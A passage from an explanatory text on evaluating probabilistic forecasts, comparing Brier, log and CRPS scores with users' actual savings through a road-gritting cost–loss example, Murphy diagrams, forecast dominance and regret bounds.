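For yes/no events, the first view is too strong. Murphy's result needs only the recorded forecasts and outcomes, so it avoids the problem of the unknown true distribution. Du also objects that scores other than the log score may depend largely on probabilities given to outcomes that did not happen. This can be true for temperatures or a three-candidate election. With only two outcomes, however, the Brier score is (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The score therefore depends only on p and always improves as p increases.

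Du advises replacing the score with the users' own gains and losses where these are known. This is harder to answer, because a service that knew its users' thresholds would have no reason to weight all thresholds equally, as the Brier score does. But Du also says that such gains and losses are usually hard to write down. A service with only a rough idea of its users' thresholds can still choose weights to match, and the resulting proper score will have a monetary meaning.

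The interpretation is therefore exact, but it concerns an imaginary population. The few studies that Richardson found of real decisions suggest that this population is unrealistic:

| Decision | C/L |
|---|---|
| Drying raisins | 0.03 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02–0.05 |
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01–0.12 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 |

All of these ratios are 0.125 or lower, while seven-eighths of the users in Murphy's calculation have higher ones. The log score puts more weight on low thresholds, but it puts just as much on thresholds above 87.5%, and none of these decisions has a threshold that high. Four kinds of decision are too few to represent all users, and the fireworks example shows that some users do have high thresholds. Still, people rarely buy protection that costs nearly as much as the loss it prevents, so low ratios are probably more common.

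This can change which forecast is better. Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly between 1% and 12.5%, roughly the range in the table. B then saves them an average of 0.106L per decision compared with A, and none of them does worse with B. The Brier score puts A ahead by the equivalent of 0.0053L. A service that relied on it would choose A, and these users would lose 20 times as much as the service expected to save them.

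The Brier skill score can also hide a large benefit to a minority of users. In Richardson's example, the European Centre's five-day forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which happened about 2% of the time, had a skill score of only 0.06. But users with a cost–loss ratio near 2% could get about 60% of the saving that a perfect forecast would have given them. Richardson (2001), in *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems*, warns that small differences in skill can also hide large differences in value, and proposes a general skill score that depends on how users' thresholds are distributed.

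The choice of users can affect how a weather centre uses its computing budget. In a theoretical study, Richardson found that the Brier skill score hardly improves once an ensemble has more than 30 to 50 simulations, but that users concentrated at low cost–loss ratios could benefit from several hundred when the event happens 1% of the time.

To redo the calculation for its own users, a service needs the individual forecasts and outcomes, because two mean Brier scores don't show at which thresholds the savings arose. Roulston and Smith point out that calculating the benefit to one user also requires that user's own costs, and that the result applies only to that user.

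## What one user gains at one decision threshold

A better forecast saves a user money only if it changes what they do, which in the cost–loss problem means that the user's threshold θ lies between the two forecasts. When it does, the forecast that leads to the right action for the true probability q has an expected saving of

|q − θ| × L.

The formula contains neither the distance between the two forecasts nor the difference in their scores. For models A and B, which forecast 0.05 and 0.475 when the true probability is 0.25, three users get three different results:

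| User's threshold | Expected expense with A | Expected expense with B | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25L (no protection) | 0.10L (protection) | 0.15L by using B |
| 0.40 | 0.25L (no protection) | 0.40L (protection) | 0.15L by using A |
| 0.60 | 0.25L (no protection) | 0.25L (no protection) | None |

If L is £8,000, the user with a threshold of 0.10 saves £1,200 per decision with B, and the user with a threshold of 0.40 saves the same amount with A. A's Brier score is better by the equivalent of £42.50.

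Two forecasts with equal scores can also differ in value to one user. If B's forecast were 0.45 instead of 0.475, it would tie with A's on the Brier score, but the user with a threshold of 0.10 would still save 0.15L by using B's. A tie on the Brier score means only that the gains and losses cancel out across users with evenly spread thresholds.

### What the road manager would spend

We can work out what the road manager, whose threshold is 12.5% (£1,000 for gritting against £8,000 for an icy road), would have spent last winter with the free service and with the two calibrated services that used road sensors and satellite images:

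| Service | Mean Brier score | Nights gritted | Frosts missed | Total expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free service | 0.166 | 40 | 6 | £88,000 |
| Road sensors | 0.170 | 100 | 0 | £100,000 |
| Satellite images | 0.180 | 75 | 0 | £75,000 |

The satellite service has the worst Brier score but would have cost her the least, because she would have kept the lorries in the depot on the 25 nights when it forecast 0%. The sensor service never forecast less than 20%, so she would have gritted every night, as she would with no forecast.

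Suppose two calibrated services both score 0.145, as the firm does. One forecasts 0% on 42 mild nights and 52% on the other 58, with frost on 30 of those 58. The other forecasts 15% on 74 nights, with frost on 11, and 73% on 26 nights, with frost on 19. She would spend £58,000 with the first and £100,000 with the second, which are about the best and worst results that a calibrated service with that score could give her. Switching from the free service to one that scores 0.021 better could therefore save her £30,000 or cost her £12,000, before any fee.

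### How to draw and read a Murphy diagram

A Murphy diagram shows the result for every threshold. The height of a forecast's curve at threshold θ is the average penalty over all cases in the record. A false alarm, where the forecast was above θ but the event did not happen, counts 2θ. A miss, where the forecast was at or below θ and the event happened, counts 2(1 − θ). All other cases count zero. These penalties are twice the user's waste in units of L, so that the area under the curve equals the mean Brier score.

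With the satellite service, for example, users whose thresholds are below 40% protect on 75 nights, of which 45 are mild. The height is therefore 0.45 × 2θ, or 0.1125 at the road manager's threshold. Users with higher thresholds never protect and miss all 30 frosts, so the height there is 0.30 × 2(1 − θ). The same method gives these heights for all three services:

| Threshold | Free service | Road sensors | Satellite images |
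|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.045 |
| 12.5% | 0.145 | 0.175 | 0.113 |
| 25% | 0.170 | 0.270 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.300 |
| 75% | 0.270 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

One user's saving per decision is half the vertical gap between the two curves at that user's threshold, multiplied by L. At the manager's threshold of 12.5%, the gap between the sensor and satellite curves is 0.0625, so the satellite service saves the manager £250 a night. The curves cross at 29%. The sensor service is better between 29% and 70%, and the curves coincide above 70%.

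Curves for real forecasts also cross. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues compared next-day forecasts of solar flares of at least a certain strength, using records from 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast, ASSA, had a Brier score of 0.184, against 0.193 for MCSTAT from Trinity College Dublin. But MCSTAT's curve was lower at thresholds up to about 30%, and ASSA's was lower above 50%. Someone who takes precautions at a 20% chance of a flare would have done better with MCSTAT, despite its worse Brier score.

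MCSTAT also separated days with flares from days without them better than ASSA did, but its calibration was worse. The Brier score components that Dimitriadis and colleagues report imply that correcting both forecasts' calibration errors would lower MCSTAT's score to 0.159 and ASSA's to 0.176. These corrected scores make both forecasts look better than they are, because the corrections come from the same days as the scores. Still, a user who can recalibrate the forecasts might prefer MCSTAT even at thresholds where the published version of ASSA did better.

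Loveday and colleagues found a narrower reversal in thunderstorm forecasts for the tropical waters north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23. The Bureau of Meteorology's forecasters edit an automated forecast by hand. The edited forecasts for the next day had a better Brier score than the automated ones and did at least as well at most thresholds, but worse between 22% and 29%.

Loveday and colleagues attribute this to the forecasters' habit of capping the probability just below 30% when storms are only "possible" in the Bureau's outlook. The cap can explain the improvement at thresholds of 30% and above. It explains the harm below 30% less convincingly, because a user with a threshold of 25% would take protection whether the forecast was 29% or 45%. That harm seems more likely to come from another edit. Where the chance of rain is above 34%, the forecasters raise the chance of a thunderstorm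 to at least 30% so that a storm icon appears in the public forecast. If they raise 20% to 30%, users with thresholds between those values start taking protection.

### When accuracy rises and value falls

If the manager switched from the satellite service to the sensor service, the Brier score of her forecasts would improve from 0.180 to 0.170, but her spending would rise by £25,000. Allan Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer drew attention to such cases in 1987. According to Doswell and Brooks, the pair argued that value can fall as accuracy rises because one number cannot measure every aspect of accuracy, even for simple yes/no forecasts.

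Doswell and Brooks describe a forecaster judged by the share of events for which a warning was issued. The forecaster can raise this share just by issuing more warnings, which makes the forecasts less valuable to anyone for whom false alarms are expensive. The sensor and satellite services show that a better score can still mean less value to some users when both forecasts are calibrated and the score is strictly proper, as the Brier score is.

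The problem is harder still with more than two outcomes, because measures of accuracy and measures of value then do not in general rank forecasts the same way. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* illustrates this result, which comes from earlier work, with a fruit grower who chooses among three actions to protect an orchard under three possible states of the weather.

### The umbrella problem

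A forecast may also have to reach a certain quality before it is worth anything to a particular user. *Quality/Value Relationship for Imperfect Information in the Umbrella Problem* (Katz and Murphy, 1987) uses the choice of whether to carry an umbrella to show how the value of imperfect information changes as its quality improves. We can use a simple forecast for the road manager to work out the quality at which value begins.

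Suppose a service sends her the message "frost likely" on 30% of nights and "frost unlikely" on the rest. Let r measure the quality of the service, from 0 for no information to 1 for perfect information. The probability of frost is 0.3 + 0.7r after "frost likely" and 0.3 − 0.3r after "frost unlikely", so the overall probability of frost is 30% for every r.

She would grit every night without a forecast, so the service can save her money only if "frost unlikely" brings the probability below 12.5%, which requires

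0.3 − 0.3r < 0.125, or r > 0.583.

Beyond that point, she saves 0.125L − (0.3 − 0.3r)L on each of the 70% of nights with that message. If she reads the messages as calibrated probabilities, their Brier score is 0.21(1 − r²):

| Quality r | Chance of frost after "frost unlikely" | Brier score | Average saving per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.210 | £0 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 0.158 | £0 |
| 0.6 | 12% | 0.134 | £28 |
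| 0.8 | 6% | 0.076 | £364 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | £700 |

The service could improve its Brier score from 0.210 to 0.139 without saving her anything. A further improvement of about the same size, to 0.076, would save her £364 a night.

The minimum quality is 1 − θ/b for a user whose threshold θ is below the long-run frequency b, and (θ − b)/(1 − b) for a user whose threshold is above it. Only a user whose threshold equals b benefits from the smallest improvement, because without a forecast that user has no strong reason to choose either action.

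These minimums apply to a service with only two messages. The manager needs a Brier skill score of at least 34% from such a service. The satellite service scores only 14%, but it saves her £25,000 compared with gritting every night because some of its forecasts are well below her threshold of 12.5%. To show that a forecast is useful to her, a seller should therefore report how often it falls below that threshold and how often frost comes on those nights.

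### When one forecast is better for everyone

One forecast dominates another if it does at least as well at every threshold. Its Murphy curve is then never above the other's, and its mean score is at least as good under every proper score. In the solar flare comparison, the forecast from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) dominated ASSA, so nobody who acted on the published probabilities in the cost–loss problem would have done better with ASSA.

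If a user follows a calibrated forecast of p, the expected expense is pL or θL, whichever is smaller. It therefore rises with p up to the threshold θ and then stays level. Dominance arises because splitting a group of nights with the same forecast into nights when the event is more likely and nights when it is less likely can lower the average expense but never raise it.

Suppose the free service corrected its calibration error and forecast 10% on 60 nights and 60% on the other 40. A more detailed service might split those 40 nights, forecasting 40% on 20 of them, 8 of which had frost, and 80% on the other 20, 16 of which had frost. The detailed service dominates the corrected free service, and its Brier score is 0.134, against 0.150.

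Dominance means that no user would lose money with the dominant forecast, but only users with thresholds between 40% and 80% would save any. A user with a 60% threshold would save 0.04L a night, or £32,000 over the winter if L is £8,000. The road manager would save nothing, because she grits on all 40 nights either way.

Krüger and Ziegel (2019) show in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* that if forecasts A and B are both calibrated, A dominates B if and only if A is larger in "convex order". This means that the average of any convex function of the forecasts is at least as large for A as for B. Roughly, A's probabilities are more spread out, but a larger variance is not enough. The sensor service's forecasts have a variance of 0.04 and the satellite service's have 0.03, yet neither dominates.

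Krüger and Ziegel note that when forecasts of yes/no events take a limited number of values, their condition matches a 1983 theorem by the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg. The theorem concerns sufficiency. Forecast A is sufficient for forecast B if someone who sees only A, and perhaps tosses a coin, could produce forecasts statistically as good as B. For example, a customer of the detailed service can reproduce the corrected free service by replacing both 40% and 80% with 60%. A user of the free service can't turn 60% back into 40% and 80% without knowing which nights should get which forecast.

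One forecaster can dominate another without having all of the other's information. In an example from Krüger and Ziegel, the outcome is the sum of four independent random amounts with the same distribution. Forecaster A knows the first two and B knows only the third. If both use their information correctly, A dominates B even though A does not know the third amount.

This result requires calibration, because random noise also spreads forecasts out but makes them worse. If the forecasts aren't calibrated, the user has to compare their Murphy curves directly.

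Palmer and Richardson report a case of dominance in which the European Centre's ensemble had greater value than its single high-resolution simulation at every cost–loss ratio. The single simulation was no better than the long-run frequency for users with very high or very low ratios, so these users gained the ensemble's entire value. Users in between gained only the difference in value between the two forecasts.

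Even an ensemble does not always dominate a single simulation. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* describes an American comparison of one-day forecasts in which most users could get more value from the ensemble. The exceptions were users whose possible loss was two to five times the cost of protection, which corresponds to thresholds between 20% and 50%.

### What a score can guarantee to one user

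A proper score does place a limit on how badly a forecast can serve a single user. A user's regret is the extra expense they can expect from acting on the forecast f instead of the true probability q. If f and q are on the same side of the threshold, the regret is zero. If they are on opposite sides, the regret is |q − θ|L, which is at most |q − f|L because θ lies between them. The average of |q − f| over many cases cannot exceed the square root of the average of (q − f)². That average is the forecast's excess Brier score, the amount by which its expected score is worse than the true probability's. Therefore

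expected regret per decision ≤ L × √(excess Brier score).

Model A has an excess of 0.04, which limits any user's regret to 0.20L. The user at 0.10 has a regret of 0.15L. A user whose threshold is just above 0.05 would have a regret of nearly 0.20L, so the limit is close to the worst case here.

But this limit is a weak guarantee for good forecasts because it depends on the square root of the excess. An excess of 0.01 limits regret to 0.1L, or £800 a night for the road manager, while the average regret across evenly spread thresholds is only 0.005L. To halve the limit, a forecaster must cut the excess to a quarter of its size.

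Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, gives a general version of this limit and proves that no fixed multiple of the excess Brier score can replace the square root at a single threshold. Suppose the true chance of frost is 11.5%, the forecast is 13.5% and the threshold is 12.5%. The regret is 0.01L and the excess is 0.0004, so the ratio of regret (in units of L) to excess is 25. If the true chance and the forecast were both ten times closer to the threshold, the ratio would be 250.

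Other scores have the same limitation. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (Bao and Takatsu, 2024) shows that, for a broad class of strictly proper scores, the guaranteed upper bound on the distance between forecast and true probabilities cannot shrink faster than the square root of the excess score.

A fixed multiple becomes possible if a user's threshold varies smoothly from one decision to the next. Sharma derives the weighting of thresholds that gives the smallest multiple when several groups of users are plausible. In an example with three groups, this weighting reduced the multiple by 30% compared with the Brier score. But in simulations, training models with this weighting did not reliably lead to better decisions, even though it improves the worst-case guarantee.

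The larger obstacle for the road manager is that she cannot observe the excess, because she does not know the true probabilities. The firm's lead of 0.021 estimates only the difference between the two forecasts' excesses. The firm's excess could be 0 and the free service's 0.021, or they could be 0.080 and 0.101. The limit on her regret with the firm would be zero in the first case and 0.28L in the second. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025), which uses a similar limit, warns that the quantity in that limit is neither the raw Brier score nor the calibration error.

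She could use the firm's whole score of 0.145 as a cautious upper limit on its excess. That would limit her regret to 0.38L, or about £3,050 a night. This limit is correct but useless, because gritting every night wastes at most £1,000 a night.

More detailed records allow better estimates. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) divides regret into two parts. The part due to calibration error can be calculated exactly from c, the frequency with which the event occurs after each stated probability. It is |c − θ|L when c and the stated probability are on opposite sides of the threshold θ, and zero otherwise. This is why the free service's calibration error adds nothing to the road manager's regret.

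The other part remains after recalibration, because nights with the same forecast may have different true probabilities. If those probabilities have variance v around c, this part is at most

½L × (√(v + (c − θ)²) − |c − θ|).

Suppose the true probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points within each of the free service's two groups. The regret could then be as much as £312 a night for the 10% group, which is close to the manager's threshold, but at most £42 for the group with a frequency of 60%. She could therefore gain much more from a service that separates the nights now forecast at 10% into higher and lower risks of frost than from one that does the same for the other group.

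Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested how well their estimates predict what users gain from fine-tuning a model. They used 6 pre-trained language models that classified hate speech in 14 datasets, with 11 decision thresholds. Their estimate of total regret explained 83% of the variation in the gains, while the model's Brier score and standard measures of calibration error each explained no more than 20%. The test concerned the score of a single model, not the difference between two, but it supports the same conclusion, that a score that ignores the threshold poorly predicts what a user at that threshold will gain.

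Other recent work provides a guarantee for every user at once, but only against calibration error. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) builds on the calibration decision loss, which is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain by changing how they respond to each stated probability. Among cost–loss users of the free service, those with thresholds just below 80% could gain the most, nearly 0.08L a night, by treating "80%" as 60%. However, a forecaster who said 30% every night last winter would have had a calibration decision loss of zero, so this guarantee does not show that a forecast contains useful information.

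### Scoring forecasts by the user's own payoffs

A user who knows their own costs can avoid all these limits by scoring each forecast by the money they would have spent acting on it. The road manager would have spent £880 a night with the free service, £1,000 with the sensor service and £750 with the satellite service. If next winter is like the last, she should pay at most £13,000 for the satellite service rather than use the free one.

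Hu and Kash credit David Johnstone, Victor Jose and Robert Winkler (2011) with constructing proper scores directly from a decision-maker's utility function in this way. Such a score is proper because no forecast gives a better expected result than the true probability. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues for linking forecast evaluation more closely to decision-making, and notes that standard textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mention the idea.

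The road manager's score is not strictly proper. On any given night, forecasts of 13% and 99% get the same score because she grits after either. A service that cared only about this score could stop distinguishing between those two probabilities, which would harm a neighbouring county with a higher threshold.

Payoffs are also hard to obtain. Doswell and Brooks report that some users do not know their cost–loss ratio, and that some businesses won't say what forecasts are worth to them because they think the information gives them a competitive edge. A weather service may therefore be unable to calculate the scores its customers need.

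The manager may need only a rough idea of her threshold to rank the services. If she knew only that it was between 10% and 17%, she could still tell from the Murphy curves that the satellite service ranked first, the free service second and the sensor service last. She would need a more exact threshold only if two curves crossed within that range, and even then, near the crossing, the two services would be worth nearly the same to her. To decide on a fee, she would also need an estimate of L.

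### Users who do not act optimally

All these calculations assume that users act at the threshold that minimizes their expected expense. Suppose the manager instead grits only when the forecast is above 50%, although her costs are unchanged:

| Service | Expense if she acts above 12.5% | Expense if she acts above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Free service | £88,000 | £88,000 |
| Road sensors | £100,000 | £148,000 |
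| Satellite images | £75,000 | £240,000 |

The satellite service goes from cheapest to most expensive because it never forecasts more than 40%, so she would never grit. The free service costs the same either way because it issues no forecasts between 12.5% and 50%. A Murphy diagram cannot show her expense here, because each point on it assumes that the user's threshold equals the cost–loss ratio. To find it, she would have to count the gritted nights and missed frosts at the threshold she uses.

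Users may also misjudge how good a forecast is. *What is the true value of forecasts?* (2009) models users who start without full knowledge of a forecast's performance and learn from experience whether to use it. These users get less value from the forecast than the standard calculation predicts. The shortfall is greatest for users with intermediate cost–loss ratios and for forecasts of intermediate skill.

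False alarms can make users stop responding altogether. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith consider a forecaster who issues a warning when the probability of an event exceeds a chosen level. The best level equals the users' cost–loss ratio if a fixed share of them obey the warnings, and is higher if false alarms make them less likely to obey. In their simple case, all forecast probabilities are equally common and the share of users who obey equals the warning level, so 60% obey if the warning level is 60%. For users with a cost–loss ratio of 12.5%, their equation gives a best warning level of about 59%.

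That assumption is extreme, because only one user in eight would obey a warning issued at 12.5%. Still, it shows that a forecaster who issues warnings may need to compare forecasts at a much higher probability than the users' costs suggest. Better forecasts at probabilities near 12.5% would be worth nothing to these users if they never changed which warnings the users received.

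## Score differences for quantities on a continuous scale

The road manager may want to know more than the probability of frost, since the amount of salt the lorries should spread depends on how cold the road gets. Suppose both services also forecast the night's lowest road temperature as a full probability distribution. Write F(x) for the forecast probability that the temperature will be at or below x, and y for the temperature that occurs. Then

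CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at or below x and 0 if it is not.

### What a CRPS difference measures

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every x, so a CRPS difference can have a money value, as a Brier difference can. Suppose that users all have the same loss L, that their cost–loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that their critical temperatures are spread evenly across a 20°C range covering every temperature at which the forecasts differ. The average difference in their expense is then L times half the Brier difference averaged over the range, which equals L × (CRPS difference)/40. If L is £8,000, a CRPS difference of 0.05°C is worth £10 per decision. This population is even more artificial than the one behind the Brier score, because its critical temperatures must be evenly spread as well as its cost–loss ratios.

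The CRPS is also a generalised absolute error. Let D be the average distance between the outcome and a temperature drawn at random from the forecast, and let S be the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. An equivalent formula, which Waghmare and Ziegel give, is

CRPS = D − S/2.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) equals D − S/2, where D is the average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the outcome, and S is the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. If a forecast gives equal chances to 0°C and 4°C, and the temperature turns out to be 1°C, then D and S are both 2°C and the CRPS is 1°C. A single-number forecast that misses by 1°C gets the same score. Between two single-number forecasts, the difference in average CRPS is the difference in their average absolute errors. With full distributions, the difference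 is still in degrees, but it can be large even when the centres of the two forecasts miss by the same amount.

In expectation, the CRPS difference also compares distances to the truth. If G(x) is the true probability of a temperature at or below x, a forecast's expected CRPS is

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx,

and the second integral cancels when both forecasts are for the same night. Only this reading requires the unknown true distribution. The manager can calculate Brier scores and absolute errors from the recorded forecasts and temperatures.

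### A wide forecast and a narrow one

Du gives an example in which the CRPS and the log score rank two forecasts differently. The outcome comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both forecasts are bell curves with mean 0, but one has a standard deviation of σ and the other 1/σ. If σ = 2 and the outcome is a temperature, measured in degrees above or below the forecasts' shared mean, the standard deviations are 2 degrees and 0.5 degrees.

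The average distance between independent draws from two such curves with standard deviations a and b is √(2/π) × √(a² + b²). This gives D = 1.784 and S = 2.257 for the wide forecast, and D = 0.892 and S = 0.564 for the narrow one. The expected CRPS is therefore 0.656 for the wide forecast and 0.610 for the narrow one, against 0.564 for the true distribution. Under the CRPS, the narrow forecast is better by 0.046°C. Under the log score, the wide forecast is better by about 0.71 bits, so it typically gave the outcome 63% more probability density. The two forecasts have the same expected spherical score.

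The scores at particular outcomes explain the disagreement:

| Outcome's distance from the centre | CRPS, wide | CRPS, narrow | Wide forecast's lead in log score, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.47 | 0.12 | −2.0 |
| 1° | 0.66 | 0.73 | +0.7 |
| 2° | 1.20 | 1.72 | +8.8 |
| 3° | 1.99 | 2.72 | +22.3 |

The narrow forecast scores better for outcomes near the centre and worse for those further out. Under the CRPS, its disadvantage never exceeds 0.85°C, however extreme the outcome. Under the log score, the disadvantage grows with the square of the distance, so the 4.6% of outcomes more than 2°C from the centre strongly affect the average score. Du warns against concluding from this example that either score generally favours wide or narrow forecasts.

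The road manager can't tell from either score which forecast she should use. If the expected temperature is 1° above freezing, the true chance of frost is 16%, while the wide forecast gives 31% and the narrow one 2%. With the wide forecast she would grit the road, which costs £1,000. With the narrow one she would leave it untreated, at an expected cost of £1,269. If the expected temperature is 2° above freezing, the true chance is only 2.3%, but the wide forecast gives 16%. She would still grit with the wide forecast, although the expected cost of leaving the road untreated is £182.

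### Probability on the outcome and probability near it

A score is local if it depends only on the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the outcome. Du reports that the log score is the only smooth, proper local score for continuous quantities, apart from changes of scale and added amounts that do not affect comparisons. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) uses a looser definition that also allows a score to depend on the slope and higher derivatives of the density at the outcome. Other proper scores are local under this definition, but their differences are not ratios of probabilities.

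The CRPS depends on the whole distribution, and Du's first criticism is that it can reward a forecast that gave almost no probability to what happened. Du's example uses forecasts with two peaks. In a simplified version, one forecast spreads its probability evenly over two bands of temperature, from −1.5° to −0.5° and from 0.5° to 1.5°. A rival forecast has the same shape but is 1° warmer, so its bands run from −0.5° to 0.5° and from 1.5° to 2.5°.

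If the temperature turns out to be 0°, the colder forecast scores better, with a CRPS of 0.42 against 0.54 for its rival, even though the rival gave half its probability to the band containing 0° and the colder forecast gave that band none. The two have the same S, but D is 1 for the colder forecast and 1.125 for the rival, because the rival put its other half about 2° away. The colder forecast also scores better for every other outcome between −0.5° and 0.5°.

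For any forecast, the CRPS is best when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave no probability to values there. Du points out that if a modeller adjusted only the centre of a two-peaked forecast and every outcome fell close to 0, the modeller would get the best CRPS by centring the forecast on 0, which would leave almost no probability on the values that keep occurring. Propriety does not prevent this, because the true distribution is not among the modeller's options.

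The CRPS does not always give credit for probability placed near the outcome, though its supporters often say that it does. The two-peaked example is a counterexample, because the CRPS counts the distance of all the forecast's probability from the outcome, including the half that is far away. Du traces the supporters' claim to Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein, who acknowledged that his definition of "near" was restrictive.

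That can still be what a user needs. Suppose a user must prepare for a single temperature and their loss is proportional to the error in degrees. Any temperature from −0.5° to 0.5° is a median of the colder forecast, and any from 0.5° to 1.5° is a median of its rival. If the user prepares for the middle of the range and the outcome is 0°, the error is zero with the colder forecast and 1° with its rival. The log score would rate the rival infinitely better, which suits someone betting on narrow bands of temperature but not this user.

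The criticism is stronger against some other non-local scores. Du also considers a quadratic score for densities, which is −2 times the density at the outcome plus the integral of the squared density. One forecast is a bell curve centred at −3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other is a bell curve centred at 3 with a standard deviation of 1. If the outcome is −5, the second forecast gets the better score simply because it is less concentrated, although its density at the outcome is lower and its centre is four times as far away. The CRPS ranks the two forecasts the other way round.

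### From wind speed to wind power

Du's second criticism is that a CRPS difference depends on how the scorer expresses the quantity. Wind power rises with the cube of wind speed. Suppose one single-number forecast of wind speed is 8 metres per second, another is 12, and the wind blows at 10.2:

| | Forecast of 8 | Forecast of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Error in speed | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Error in speed cubed | 549 | 667 |

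The forecast of 12 is better for speed, but the forecast of 8 is better for power. The ranking of full distributions can reverse in the same way. In Du's example, two forecasts have equal CRPS at a wind speed of 11.5 if the scorer uses speed, but at about 11.9 if the scorer uses power. At any wind speed between these values, one forecast scores better on speed and the other scores better on power.

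Converting the quantity to another scale does not change log score differences, because it multiplies both densities at the outcome by the same factor. Du therefore questions using a score for decision support if such a conversion can change which forecast scores better.

But speed and power can matter to different people. A wind farm that pays a penalty for each unit of power it fails to deliver would have lost less with the forecast of 8. A crane operator whose costs rise in proportion to the error in wind speed would have lost less with the forecast of 12. The log score ranks the two forecasts the same way for both users, so it can't be right for both. Each should score the quantity that determines their costs, which makes the CRPS's dependence on scale an advantage. The drawback is that a published CRPS difference depends on the publisher's choice of scale, which readers need to know.

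### Averages over easy and hard cases

The scale also affects an average over many cases. Doubling every temperature and every forecast doubles the CRPS, so the same relative error adds more to the average on nights when the temperature is harder to predict. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) shows that an average CRPS gives more weight to cases with large uncertainty, which can produce unintuitive rankings.

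Suppose half of all nights are settled, with a true standard deviation of 0.5°C, and the other half are unsettled, with one of 3°C. One service forecasts twice the correct spread on settled nights, and another forecasts one and a half times the correct spread on unsettled nights. Both are otherwise perfect. The table gives the amount by which each service's expected score exceeds that of the true distribution:

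| | Settled nights, CRPS | Unsettled nights, CRPS | All nights, CRPS | All nights, log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread doubled on settled nights | 0.046° | 0 | 0.023° | 0.23 bits |
| Spread 50% too large on unsettled nights | 0 | 0.084° | 0.042° | 0.09 bits |

The service with the larger relative error gets the better CRPS because that error is small in degrees. The other service gets the better log score, which here depends only on the relative error.

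Bolin and Wallin modelled pedestrian numbers on 227 streets in Stockholm and found that leaving out about 20 of the busiest streets cut the average CRPS by half. In simulations of a quantity whose volatility changes over time, they also found that choosing a model by CRPS gave the correct one considerably less often than choosing by log score.

They propose a scaled CRPS. With the sign turned so that lower is better, it is

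scaled CRPS = D/S + ½ ln S.

Dividing by S measures the forecast's error relative to the spread it predicted. Alone, this would reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, but the logarithm penalizes a large spread, and the result is a proper score. For Du's two bell curves, the score is 1.20 for the wide forecast and 1.29 for the narrow one, so it agrees with the log score. Unlike the log score, it does not require a density, so forecasters can calculate it directly from a set of simulations.

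The scaled CRPS cannot score a single-number forecast, because S is then zero, and its differences are no longer in degrees. Giving every case equal weight may also be the wrong aim. In Bolin and Wallin's example of disease cases in counties with different populations, removing the effect of scale would make each person in a small county count for more. The plain CRPS suits a user for whom a 1° error matters equally every night, while the scaled one may be better for finding the model that describes uncertainty best.

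### Epidemic forecasts on a logarithmic scale

The choice of scale matters especially for epidemics, because case numbers can grow exponentially and differ enormously between countries. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends taking the natural logarithm of both forecasts and outcomes before calculating the CRPS, to supplement the usual score.

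Suppose an outbreak has 100 cases a week and grows at a rate of 0.3 a week for four weeks, to 332. A forecaster who assumed a rate of 0.2 would predict 223 cases, 109 too few. One who assumed 0.4 would predict 495, 163 too many. Both got the growth rate wrong by the same amount, but the absolute error in cases is 50% larger for the overprediction. On the log scale, both errors are 0.4, the error of 0.1 in the weekly growth rate times four weeks.

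A small difference on this scale is also close to a percentage error, so 0.05 means the forecast was about 5% too high or too low. Bosse and colleagues show that for larger errors, the value stays close to the error divided by the average of the forecast and the outcome, even when those two differ by a factor of two or three. They find the scaled CRPS harder to interpret because it does not correspond to a relative error.

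They tested the idea on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths that seven models made for 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, so they used the weighted interval score, which approximates the CRPS. On the ordinary scale, large countries and epidemic peaks dominated the averages, and models that predicted further growth after a peak scored badly. On the log scale, missing the start of a new wave was penalised more heavily. The models' rankings on individual forecasts were mostly similar on both scales, but their rankings by average score changed noticeably. The combined forecast that the organisers recommend came first on both scales.

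A hospital planning its beds needs to know how many patients to expect, so large absolute errors should probably count for more. A health ministry deciding when to act may care more about the start of a wave, while numbers are still low. Bosse and colleagues did not try to establish which errors policymakers care about and suggest asking them.

Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every number first to handle weeks with no cases. When they added only 0.001, the smallest locations received the most weight. They also warn that taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself makes the score improper. In their example, the best strategy was then to forecast 90% of the true spread. Transforming the quantity before scoring keeps the score proper as long as the formula does not depend on the forecast or the outcome, because this only changes what the forecaster has to predict.

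### Weighting the range that matters

Users may care about only part of a scale. *Study by ASE researchers accepted in leading journal* (Amsterdam School of Economics, 2026) gives the example of someone deciding whether to sit outside on a terrace, who needs the probability of temperatures above 18°C and has little use for an exact probability of 10° to 12°. The threshold-weighted CRPS handles this by giving each x a weight:

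weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

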